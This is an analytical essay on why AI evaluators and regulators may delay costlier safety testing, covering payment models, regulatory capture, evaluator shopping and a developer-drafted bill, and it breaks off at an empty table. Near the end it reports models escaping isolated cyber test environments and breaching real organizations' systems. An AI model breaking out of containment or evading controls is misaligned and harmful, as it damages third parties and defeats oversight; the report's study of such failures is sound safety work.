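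A larger bounty does not help for long, whatever its size. If the government paid 2 per catch and no developer was careful, a thorough evaluator would expect 1.2 in bounties and make a profit of 0.2. Once developers noticed, they would become careful, and the evaluator would again lose 1. Bova and colleagues compare the result to credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, which they say failed to notice new risks.

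The government would also fail to encourage the costlier practice if it paid every evaluator the same amount whatever happened, because an evaluator using the cheaper practice would collect the same payment and still save the 1 unit. Grant-funded AI evaluators are in nearly this position, except that a donor who hears of sloppy work can decline to renew the grant.

Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough evaluator receives 1.2, spends 1 and keeps 0.2. The cheap evaluator also receives 1.2, but the government takes the money back because the evaluator misses unsafe developers that its cheap testing has encouraged. Thorough testing therefore pays better. The government must find out about the misses, but it doesn't need to judge the quality of the tests.

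### How large the payment must be

Call the payment g, the evaluator's profit before payment r_h for thorough testing and r_l for cheap testing, and the chance that cheap testing catches an unsafe developer p_l. When developers are careful only under thorough testing, a thorough evaluator always keeps its payment and ends with r_h + g. A cheap evaluator keeps its payment with probability p_l² and ends with r_l + g × p_l². The square is presumably there because developers race in pairs, so an evaluator keeps its payment only if it catches both. Thorough testing pays when

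r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

Moving the terms with g to the left gives g × (1 − p_l²) > r_l − r_h, and therefore

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

In the paper's example, r_l is 0, r_h is −1 and p_l is 0, so g must exceed 1, and a payment of 1.2 is enough.

The threshold rises if cheap testing works some of the time. If it catches half of unsafe developers, the payment must exceed 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. At 1.2, the cheap evaluator would expect 0.3 and the thorough one still 0.2. A payment of 1.2 is too little once cheap testing catches more than about 41 percent. A mediocre test is therefore harder to replace than a useless one, because an evaluator that keeps using it is often still paid. That may be acceptable if the better test is only slightly better. Bova and colleagues note that a government can choose g so that evaluators switch only when cheap testing is poor enough to justify the expense.

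The formula does not include the chance that thorough testing catches an unsafe developer. That chance has to be high enough to make developers careful, but beyond that point an evaluator earns nothing extra by raising it. If catching 60 percent of unsafe developers is enough to make developers careful, this payment gives evaluators no reason to adopt a method that catches 90 percent. An evaluator that promptly adopted one costlier practice could therefore still have no financial reason to adopt the next.

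The formula also assumes that the government finds out about every miss. This is a strong assumption, since many dangerous abilities never cause visible harm. If the government discovers only a share m of the misses, a case the paper's formula leaves out, the threshold becomes (r_l − r_h) / (m × (1 − p_l²)). If it discovers half of them, the payment must exceed 2. A payment of 1.2 would be enough only if the government discovered more than 83 percent of them. A back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the evaluator's work, is one way to raise that share without waiting for an accident.

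### Why poor testing can persist

Even the vigilant payment can fail if every developer skips precautions whatever the evaluator does. A thorough evaluator then keeps its payment only if it catches both developers in a pair, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It expects 0.43 from the government but spends 1 on testing, so it loses 0.57 on average, while a cheap evaluator breaks even. For thorough testing to pay, g × 0.36 must exceed 1, so the payment g must be above about 2.78. This is more than twice the payment in the paper and nearly three times what is needed when developers respond to testing.

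Thorough testing could change developers' behaviour, but an evaluator has to switch to it before knowing whether they will respond. With the paper's numbers, the evaluator gains 0.2 if they do and loses 0.57 if they don't, so it should switch only if it puts the chance of a response above about 74 percent. An evaluator that puts the chance at 60 percent will keep using the cheaper tests. No developer has asked it to do so, and it needs nothing from them, though from outside its choice might look like a favour to developers. The evaluator would switch if it were confident enough that developers would respond, or if someone covered its loss while they adjusted.

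The opposite problem arises when developers are careful out of habit. The payoff is then 1.2 for cursory testing and 0.2 for thorough testing, because there is nothing to miss. Evaluators that cut back lose nothing at first. Later, some developer discovers that nobody is looking closely and skips precautions, others copy it, and the market moves back towards poor testing.

Bova and colleagues calculated how often each of these situations would occur among 50 evaluators and 50 developers who occasionally try something new and otherwise copy whoever is doing better. Under the bounty, evaluators almost always ended up testing cheaply and developers taking no precautions. Under the vigilant payment, careful developers and thorough evaluators became much more common, but some evaluators still tested cheaply. These results changed little when the players copied each other more or less readily.

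The government could avoid the trap by paying more than 2.78, but evaluators would then test thoroughly even where the risk of disaster is small, and slow down developers that society would prefer to let move fast. In the paper's calculations, the expected benefit to society jumps once the payment passes 1 and falls if the payment becomes too large. Larger payments make sense when a disaster would hurt many people besides the developer, as most people who worry about advanced AI assume it would. Someone who thinks those worries are exaggerated has a consistent reason to oppose paying for costlier tests, whether or not they have ties to the industry.

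### The price of losing the next job

In the game so far, an evaluator loses nothing by annoying a developer, because developers must accept whichever evaluator they get. Bova and colleagues state that they do not model regulatory capture, although they expect it to be a serious problem. The following extension is based on DeAngelo's argument but appears in neither source.

Let D be the future work that an evaluator expects to lose by testing thoroughly, over and above what it would lose by testing cheaply. When developers are careful only under thorough testing, the thorough evaluator's profit falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − D, while the cheap evaluator stays at 0. Any D above 0.2 reverses the choice. The general condition becomes

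g > (r_l − r_h + D) / (1 − p_l²)

A small drop in the chance of repeat business is enough to reach 0.2. If thorough testing costs an extra $1 million, the thorough evaluator's margin is $200,000. Suppose the developer's future projects are worth $5 million to the evaluator. If thorough testing makes the developer five percentage points less likely to come back, the expected loss is $250,000, and cheap testing pays better. This can happen without any threat from the developer, as long as the evaluator suspects that thorough testing might make it less welcome. *Contingent economic rents*, an experiment with 73 audit partners, found that expected future income can bias auditors' judgement by strengthening their wish to keep the client.

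D varies by practice. It should be close to zero when an evaluator isolates its own test computers, but it could easily exceed the evaluator's margin when the practice is longer testing before release. So if dependence delays adoption, the delays should be longest for practices that are expensive for developers, even if they cost the evaluator little. If evaluators were equally slow to adopt practices that are inexpensive for developers, that would point to another cause, such as a lack of money or staff.

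For an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR, D consists of access and information. The dollar figures are then harder to estimate, but the comparison is the same.

D can also be negative. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers may pay more for a prestigious evaluator, and that a developer may struggle to win users' trust if a rival can show a more relevant and reliable evaluation. Such a developer wants thorough testing, or at least wants people to know that it took place. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and got wider access five months later, which is consistent with D being zero or negative for that one relationship.

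### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that dislikes thorough testing can switch to another evaluator. Bova and colleagues expect that if the market sets prices, developers will probably pay more to evaluators they think will judge them favourably. This evaluator shopping adds to the pressure from D because it rewards leniency directly.

Suppose developers pay lenient evaluators 0.5 more than thorough ones. The gap between r_l and r_h grows from 1 to 1.5, and so does the payment needed to close it. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough evaluator still earns 0.2, but a lenient one earns 0.5. An evaluator that has never lost a client may then cut its testing because it sees lenient competitors making more money. Bova and colleagues warn that the extra pay from developers may be larger than anything a government offers when being first to market is very valuable.

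Shopping for favourable evaluations can weaken testing even if every evaluator is honest and thorough. Suppose a developer privately hires three evaluators, each with an independent 60 percent chance of finding a certain danger, and publishes only the most favourable report. The public learns of the danger only if all three find it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If the developer had to publish all three reports, that probability would be about 94 percent, because only one evaluator would need to find the danger. Real evaluators use similar methods and would often miss the same things, so the true difference is probably smaller, but a developer that can keep unfavourable reports private still gains from ordering more evaluations.

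Developers can shop around only if they have several evaluators to choose from, and in AI the choice is narrow because so few people have the skills. A developer that wants a thorough test of a biological risk may find only a handful of organizations able to do it, which gives those organizations some bargaining power. Where testing is voluntary, however, the developer can also choose not to hire an evaluator at all. California's law leaves developers that option, but in the regulatory market that Bova and colleagues describe, a developer cannot deploy its advanced systems without an evaluator.

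### When reputation pushes the other way

An evaluator that tests cheaply may miss a danger that everyone later sees. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, describe how large clients give auditors reasons to be lenient and reasons to be strict. No single client provided a significant part of the income of any of the five biggest American accounting firms, but the firms worked through local offices, where an average client made up about 8 percent of the business, measured by clients' sales. Losing a large client could mean dismissals in the office and lower pay for its partners. But a bad audit of that client could damage the office's reputation locally and expose the firm to a huge lawsuit. Reynolds and Francis calculate that a claim for a 10 percent fall in the value of a company like General Motors would exceed any of the five firms' yearly worldwide revenue. They found no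 sign that offices were more lenient with their largest clients.

To add reputation to the extended model, let R be the value of the future work that an evaluator protects by testing thoroughly, which makes an accident less likely to reveal something it missed. Thorough testing then pays if 0.2 − D + R is above zero. Suppose D is 0.5 and the evaluator's work for other clients is worth 20. If thorough testing lowers its chance of a ruinous mistake by three percentage points, R is 0.6 and thorough testing pays by 0.3. For an evaluator with the same D and the same reduction in risk, but other work worth only 5, R is 0.15 and thorough testing loses by 0.15. As in DeAngelo's argument about size, the evaluator with more work for other clients has more to lose from a mistake.

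Concern for reputation may give AI evaluators less reason for caution than it gave the big accounting firms. Much of those firms' caution came from the threat of lawsuits, whereas an AI evaluator that isn't legally liable to the people a model harms mainly risks its reputation. Its mistakes may also take longer to discover. When a company goes bankrupt, people soon question last year's audit, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may be available for months without anyone using it that way, and by then the developer may have replaced it.

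Readers must also be able to tell thorough testing from cheap testing, or at least recognize evaluators that usually test thoroughly. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work by Nicholas Dopuch and Simunic, who argued that an auditor's credibility must rest on something people can observe, such as its name, because the details of the audit stay private. Well-known evaluators can benefit from this, but a new evaluator that pays for better elicitation and isn't allowed to publish its methods bears the whole cost and gets little credit. A restriction on publication can therefore reduce R even if it never hides a finding.

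Reputation doesn't help if people admire evaluators mainly for catching developers out. An evaluator whose thorough testing has made developers careful then has nothing impressive to show, while one that exaggerates a problem gets attention. Bova and colleagues therefore want reputation systems to reward truthfulness instead of the number of problems an evaluator reports. This would also protect the reputation of an evaluator that tests a model for six months and finds nothing alarming.

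### A simulation of an evaluator that charges developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, one evaluator, customers, funders, a news outlet and a regulator. In some runs, all of these follow fixed rules. In others, language models make the decisions for the developers, the funders and the regulator.

To test evaluator capture, Dave and colleagues made the evaluator a company that sells its services to developers. Developers could pay to submit a model several times and have only the best score count, and to learn early how new tests would award points. This resembles evaluator shopping, except that the developer tries one evaluator repeatedly instead of trying several. If scores contain random error, ten attempts raise the expected best score by about one and a half standard deviations even when the model has not improved.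 As a real example, Dave and colleagues cite Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of its models on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

The evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. In 30 rule-based runs, market concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, was 0.041 higher with paid evaluation, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five. In two runs with language models, concentration was 0.029 lower with paid evaluation. Dave and colleagues call the difference in sign suggestive but say neither effect is established.

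The only results reported on the usefulness of test scores come from the two language-model runs. The gap between a model's published score and how well it served its users widened by 0.011 in one run and 0.008 in the other. Developers also spent a slightly smaller share of their budgets on safety. Both changes fit the worry that paid evaluation makes scores less informative, but two runs are too few to establish how large the effect is or whether it would appear in more runs. The runs also used the setting most favourable to score inflation, with no delay between submitting a model and seeing its score.

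The simulation is even less informative about delays in adopting costlier practices. It models leaderboards, which rank many products by score, whereas METR or a government institute examines one developer's model for specific dangers. The simulated evaluator has no competitors and no reputation to lose. It also never chooses between a cheap test and a thorough one, because Dave and colleagues set the rules for fees and repeated attempts in advance.

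### Where real evaluators differ from the models

Bova and colleagues assume that an evaluator can choose thorough testing on its own. This assumption fits decisions such as whether to isolate the evaluator's computers or put more effort into prompts. It fits access to model weights badly, because the developer can refuse access no matter how much the evaluator is paid. A legal right of access might overcome that refusal if the evaluator were willing to use it.

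They also assume that developers can see how well an evaluator tests before they decide how careful to be. This is plausible because a developer that runs the servers can see how many queries an evaluator sends, how long it works and which versions of the model it asks for. The public and the government usually see much less. An evaluator that tests less thoroughly may therefore be able to hide this from everyone except the developer, which has the least reason to complain.

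The evaluators in the model want profit. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and many of its staff could presumably earn more elsewhere, so a profit of −1 would not by itself stop it from testing thoroughly. For such an evaluator, testing thoroughly means giving up other work. It may have good reasons to prefer several quick tests to one thorough one, but someone who counts only how deeply it tested each AI model would see that choice as delay. Caring about safety doesn't remove D either, since an evaluator may fear losing access precisely because it wants to use that access to prevent harm.

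None of the numbers come from measurements of real evaluators. Bova and colleagues chose an extra cost of 1 and a payment of 1.2 to illustrate the mechanism, and the values for D and R are invented. The arithmetic shows that a small expected loss can change a decision when the margin is thin, but it is not evidence that AI evaluators have thin margins, that developers punish thorough ones, or that any evaluator has delayed a practice for this reason.

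Finally, the government in the model wants evaluators to find faults, has the money to pay them and takes the payment back when they fail to find them. A real government may also want its AI industry to grow quickly, or may lack the staff to discover what an evaluator missed. In either case it might never offer a payment of 1.2, and evaluators would keep using the cheaper tests even if every developer welcomed them back.

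## Why would a public regulator wait, and when is waiting not capture?

A regulator with a public budget and a legal right of access doesn't depend on developers for fees or invitations. The industry can still slow it down by changing what officials believe a stricter practice would cost or achieve. Suppose officials are considering whether to require three months of outside testing before each major model is released. They estimate that the tests would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5 percent to 3 percent, which is worth $200 million per model on average, and that the tests and the wait would cost the developer $150 million. On these invented figures the rule is worth adopting, but only by $50 million, so a modest change in either estimate would reverse the decision.

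### How an industry influences officials it does not pay

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information in nine. The status of technology executives and influence through the media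 each came up in seven.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors.

Lobbying is common partly because a rule's costs fall on few people while its benefits are spread over many. In the example, one developer bears the whole $150 million, while the $200 million benefit might be spread over 100 million households at $2 each. Hardly anyone would write to a regulator over $2, but the developer could spend millions on lobbyists and still save money by blocking the rule. Officials therefore hear much more about the costs than the benefits. George Stigler built his 1971 theory of regulation on this imbalance. When two members of Congress circulated a draft AI law with mandatory audits in June 2026, the trade group NetChoice supported it in general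 but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets, Roll Call (2026) reported. In 2023, industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

The imbalance has probably shrunk since the interviews. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86 percent of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. Voters who are already worried can support regulation without first working out their own $2 stake in it.

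Officials also rely on developers for the numbers used to weigh a rule's costs and benefits. A developer knows best what three months of delay would cost it, and if it claims $250 million and nobody can check, the rule appears to cost $50 million more than it is worth. The developer may also be the only one that knows how often its models misbehave, which affects the rule's benefit. One expert told Wei and colleagues about companies "stonewalling or slow-walking" when officials ask questions. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. But the same staffer recalled industry witnesses who mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer, so a regulator that stopped listening would also lose useful information.

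Shared outlook and status influence regulators less visibly. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about finance, used the term cultural capture for what happens when regulators come to see things as the industry does because they identify with its people, move in the same circles or look up to them. In AI, one expert said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", but none suggested that regulators identified with the industry in the way Kwak described. If officials in the example absorbed the developer's confidence in its own safeguards, they might estimate that outside tests would cut the risk only from 5 to 4 percent. The benefit would then fall to $100 million and the rule would fail, even though no one had lied to the officials and they sincerely believed that no one had influenced them. A shared outlook can also make officials stricter in some areas. Many people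 at AI companies fear biological weapons, and they may pass on that fear along with their lack of interest in fraud.

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to avoid a rule the developer dislikes. The $50 million gain goes to the public, but the official alone would lose the job offer. Two experts brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Others thought such moves did not matter much yet. Job prospects can also make officials stricter, because someone who wrote a complicated audit rule is valuable to every company that must comply with it. One expert expected the people who wrote the first AI rules to be "highly sought after".

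Some regulators have a duty to help the industry grow as well as to regulate it. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. If officials count half of the developer's loss again, as a failure of their own mission, the cost rises to $225 million and the rule fails. This dual role can slow a regulator even if no company contacts it.

Competition between countries adds a cost that is especially hard to estimate. If officials believe that three months of delay would help a foreign rival catch up, and value this at even $60 million, they will reject the rule. One of the experts says companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. President Trump has made the same argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση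 μοντέλων* (2026), and he may well believe it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares the concern about China but argues that stricter export controls would protect the American lead and so give companies time to be more careful. The extra cost would also disappear if the rival country imposed the same wait.

### What interviews and press reports can show

The interview counts show which channels experts notice, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a decision. Showing the experts a table probably also made some channels easier to recall. When the interviews took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about how regulators behave once they have powers.

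Birhane and colleagues (2026) used press coverage instead. They coded 100 news stories and found 249 cases of industry influence across 27 mechanisms. This much larger collection is useful for learning what forms influence takes.

A news story can rarely establish that influence changed a decision. A reporter may find out that a company met officials in March and that the officials dropped a rule in May. To know whether the meeting mattered, the reporter would have to know what the officials would have done without it, and they may have already decided in February to drop the rule. Journalists also have more reason to write about a suspicious meeting than about the many meetings after which nothing changed. Because formal lobbying leaves public records and a shared outlook leaves almost none, the number of cases under each mechanism partly reflects how easy it is to report on. Several stories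 may also describe the same episode.

### When a regulator gains from wider use of AI

A regulator with a duty to promote AI does better when more people use it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which regulators have this incentive. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for effective regulation. As in Bova and colleagues' game, players tend to copy whoever is doing better.

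In a simplified example with invented numbers, a regulator gains 4 if everyone uses AI and loses 1 if it regulates strictly. If people use AI regardless of how well it is regulated, a strict regulator ends up with 3 and a lax one with 4. Regulators therefore become lax even though nobody has lobbied them.

Now suppose that a share s of users will use AI only under a strict regulator, and that everyone else uses it anyway. The strict regulator still ends up with 3. The lax one loses the careful users and gets 4 × (1 − s). Strict regulation pays when

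4 − 1 > 4 × (1 − s)

which simplifies to s > 1/4. In general, s × b must exceed c, where b is what the regulator gains from full use of AI and c is the cost of strict regulation. If only 10 percent of users are careful, strict regulation falls short by 0.6, and the government could make up the difference with a reward for regulators that do their job well.

Alalawi and colleagues found that both careful users and government rewards can sustain strict regulation. Careful users are enough only if effective regulation does not cost too much. Rewards produce some safe development and some trust, but only if the AI system is not too risky for its users.

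Careful users may be rare in reality. In a survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 91 percent of North American respondents said their organizations used AI for at least one purpose. Most of these organizations presumably started before any American law required outside tests of the models. Users also can't easily tell a strict regulator from a lax one, and many have no choice about the AI their employer or bank uses. A serious accident could make many more of them careful, but a regulator that waits for one acts too late to prevent it.

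### A bill drafted by a developer

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its draft of a federal AI safety law. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would assess developers regularly and would have 72 hours to report any such danger to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

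To block the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, according to the draft quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

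Lawmakers already had a bill that was stricter than the draft. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. The draft was also weaker in places than the framework Anthropic (2026) had published in June as the basis for a law.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
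|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators with no financial interest in the developer; licensing as an option | Evaluators licensed through Commerce | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | An agency or a court, with several options | Commerce | A court, if Commerce asks |
| Changes to standards | Possible through an agency | Broad powers for Commerce | Almost entirely up to Congress |
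| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Mostly replaced | Mostly replaced, and states could not suspend models |

The conditions for blocking a model would also influence what evaluators test. A finding that a model could kill 40 people, or help criminals commit large-scale fraud, would not let Commerce ask for an order under this law, so evaluators would have less reason to look for such dangers. Kalkar and colleagues object that a focus on catastrophic risk puts an agenda defined by developers ahead of more common harms. There is a reasonable case for starting with the largest harms when skilled evaluators are so few, but Congress could do that and still let the government act on smaller ones.

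The requirement that a risk be imminent might discourage costlier testing even more than the required number of deaths does. A six-month study will often find that a model could become dangerous with better tools or a little more training. That is useful to know early, but because the danger is not imminent, Commerce could do little with the finding under the draft. In court, a quick test for immediate dangers would be almost as useful as the longer study.

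The draft could also cause delay by keeping Commerce from updating the rules. Suppose research in 2028 showed that evaluators needed access to model internals to find certain dangers. Commerce could probably respond with a new standard under the FRONTIER Act, but under the draft, Congress would have to pass another law. The delay would then be the fault of the people who wrote and passed the draft, since Commerce could not adopt the better practice itself. Anthropic's June framework would have done more for thorough testing, because one of its options let an agency act if an evaluator had too little time or access to test properly.

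thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a statement about the draft from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that Anthropic had turned its June framework into a draft bill for a few congressional offices that wanted to see it in that form, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He said that the threshold came directly from California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He also said that the draft went further than earlier ideas by allowing a court to stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and by requiring developers to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

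The reporting duty partly addresses thezvi's criticism that the Hugging Face hack "would not trigger anything" under the draft's thresholds, because Anthropic would want the developer to report such a hack. The government still could not have blocked the models over the hack unless it could have shown that something much worse was imminent.

Hashim thinks Anthropic is putting its business interests ahead of safety. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) also reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI offers a more charitable explanation. He notes that the draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president hostile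 to a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to fear such abuse, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

This fear is also a business interest, so the two explanations overlap. But the fear explains the choice of a court much better than it explains letting evaluators certify themselves. Licensing would give a hostile president some power over evaluators, but Congress could assign it to a more independent body. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, considers licensing the minimum needed to stop evaluators from competing to offer the least bothersome audit.

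Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Amodei published principles for AI legislation that went further, including tests by government agencies or licensed third parties and a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom. Like the railroad lawyer's letter of 1892, the draft is evidence of what someone in the industry wanted. It showed how a developer can shape the options that lawmakers consider, but by 30 November it had not become law or delayed any test.

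Developers can also set the agenda in less controversial ways. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, an earlier law on transparency and safety frameworks, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a law usefully brings careless companies up to the level of the rest, but it doesn't make the leading developers adopt anything more expensive. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that some large companies want this kind of law because it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up.

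### Good reasons to wait

A regulator may wait because it doubts that the stricter practice works, but doubt alone is a weak reason. If officials think the tests are equally likely to cut the chance of the $10 billion accident by 4 percentage points or not at all, the expected reduction is still 2 points and the expected benefit is still $200 million. Uncertainty is a stronger reason to wait when officials can learn something by waiting and acting now would mean spending money they could not get back.

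Suppose developers release one major model a year for the next five years. Running the tests costs $150 million a year, as before, and setting up secure test centres costs another $200 million at the start. A study will show in a year whether the tests work. If officials adopt the rule now and the tests turn out to be useless, they can drop it after the first year. The table gives the net benefit in millions of dollars.

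| | Tests work | Tests don't work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 5 × (400 − 150) − 200 = 1,050 | −150 − 200 = −350 | 350 |
| Wait for the study | 4 × (400 − 150) − 200 = 800 | 0 | 400 |

Adopting the rule now would do more good than never adopting it, but waiting a year would do even more. A regulator could reach this conclusion without hearing from any developer.

Whether waiting is justified also depends heavily on the size of the accident. If the accident would cost $20 billion, adopting now is worth $1.35 billion on average and waiting is worth $1.2 billion, so officials should not wait. Waiting is even harder to justify if the accident is irreversible, because the regulator could not correct its mistake. This is why thezvi criticizes Anthropic for comparing AI with workplace safety and chemicals, where mistakes are usually smaller.

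The calculation assumes that someone is running the study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature that required those methods now might create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. But methods improve mainly when people use them, and a regulator that waits without paying for research or trying the tests on one developer may know no more a year later. Anthropic also said in June that a mature system of independent evaluation did not exist, but it proposed that developers hire evaluators within six months of a law's passage instead of waiting for such a system to develop.

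Many regulators also have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. American presidents have required this of federal agencies for most major rules since 1981. The duty is sensible, but costs such as salaries and lost sales are easier to document than the benefit of preventing an accident that has never happened. In the example, a court or a budget office might accept the $150 million but reject the estimate that tests reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. Officials who expect this may wait until an accident provides evidence. They would be following the law, although an industry can lobby for a law that makes benefits hard to count.

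A small budget can keep a regulator from adopting costlier safety practices, just as developers' influence can. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft law NetChoice objected to would give CAISI $100 million a year. That is half of what Anthropic alone expects to put into its partnership with Accenture on average each year. With $100 million a year, a regulator could not run a long test with human participants on every major model.

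A regulator may also lack the legal power to act. CAISI, for example, can't require three months of testing. But governments can sometimes use laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a de facto licensing regime. The American government could therefore act against a leading developer without a special AI law, though it may not have been able to use export controls to order a longer test. The case is also evidence that AI companies as a group don't control the government, though some may still have more influence than others.

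Elected leaders may decide that a regulator should wait. Early in 2026, according to IAPP, the White House said that Congress must not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Republicans in Congress have largely followed Trump in rejecting regulation. An agency that obeys such a decision is doing its job, even if its own scientists would prefer longer tests, and critics are wrong to blame it. They may still ask why the leaders chose to wait. The reasons could include lobbying, a sincere fear of losing to China, or a belief that AI is not very dangerous.

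### Telling the explanations apart

To judge whether developers are influencing a regulator, as with an evaluator, it helps to compare how it handles practices that cost developers a lot with how it handles practices that cost them nothing. For instance, a regulator could publish its scoring rules or have a second team repeat its calculations at no cost to developers. If it does such things promptly and delays only what developers dislike, influence becomes a more plausible explanation for the delay.

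This comparison can't separate influence from an honest cost-benefit duty, because costs to developers are real and a careful regulator counts them. One way to separate the two is to check how the regulator treats companies without lobbyists. If it makes small developers accept a test that costs $10 for every $13 of expected benefit, but refuses to impose a test with the same ratio on the largest ones, cost-benefit analysis does not explain the difference. Another way is to check where the estimates come from. A regulator that accepts a developer's figure of $250 million without asking for the accounts depends on that developer for information, even if it follows its legal duty perfectly.

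Timing helps test the other explanations. A regulator that says it is waiting for a study should be able to name the study and should act soon after a favourable result. If it instead finds a new reason to wait, it probably was not waiting for the study.

| What an observer might find | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Long delays even for practices that cost developers nothing | Lack of money or staff, or slowness |
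| Quick adoption once a study or a new budget arrives | Real uncertainty, or lack of money |
| Lower estimates of the benefit after meetings with a developer, with no new evidence | Influence, or a shared outlook |
| Stricter treatment of companies without lobbyists, at the same ratio of benefit to cost | Influence |
| A change of course when political leaders change but lobbying does not | Elected leaders' choices |
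| No action even after the law gives clear powers | Anything except a lack of powers |

None of these observations is conclusive. A developer may give officials new evidence at a private meeting that justifies changing their estimate. Public records of what the developer said, and of the estimates before and after, would let outsiders judge whether the change was justified. Such scrutiny is currently difficult even for lawmaking. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks before the public had seen the text.

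A better test may come soon in the United States, where Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president. If Congress gives CAISI compulsory testing powers and $100 million a year, and CAISI still lets developers set the length of tests, a lack of powers would no longer explain the wait and a lack of money would explain less of it. Investigators would then have to find out whether CAISI was acting on White House instructions, its own doubts about longer tests, or what developers had told it.

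## Which costlier practices have AI evaluators adopted late, and was dependence the reason?

Comparing five practices that evaluators adopted late, or still haven't fully adopted, gives a rough check on whether dependence was the reason. Only two of them need the developer's consent: longer testing before release and deeper access to models. The other three are isolating the evaluator's own test computers, running trials in which people use a released model, and timing how long people take to do long tasks.

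### Isolated test environments

To find out how good a model is at hacking, evaluators usually build a simulated computer network, hide a piece of information in it and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. If the test computers are connected to the internet, the model may attack real organizations. Closing the connection costs little money but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers download tools and look things up. A model that can't do this may seem less dangerous than it is. Isolation therefore conflicts with stronger elicitation, and an evaluator that wants both has to build a connection that lets the model reach only certain parts of the internet.

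On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its own cyber tests and began to review them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

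Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers, had built the environment for those runs. Similar cases involving OpenAI, Meta and Google soon became known, all in environments Irregular had set up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case in its own environment.

| Developer of the models | Who set up the environment | Did the evaluator intend internet access? | When the public learned of it |
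|---|---|---|---|
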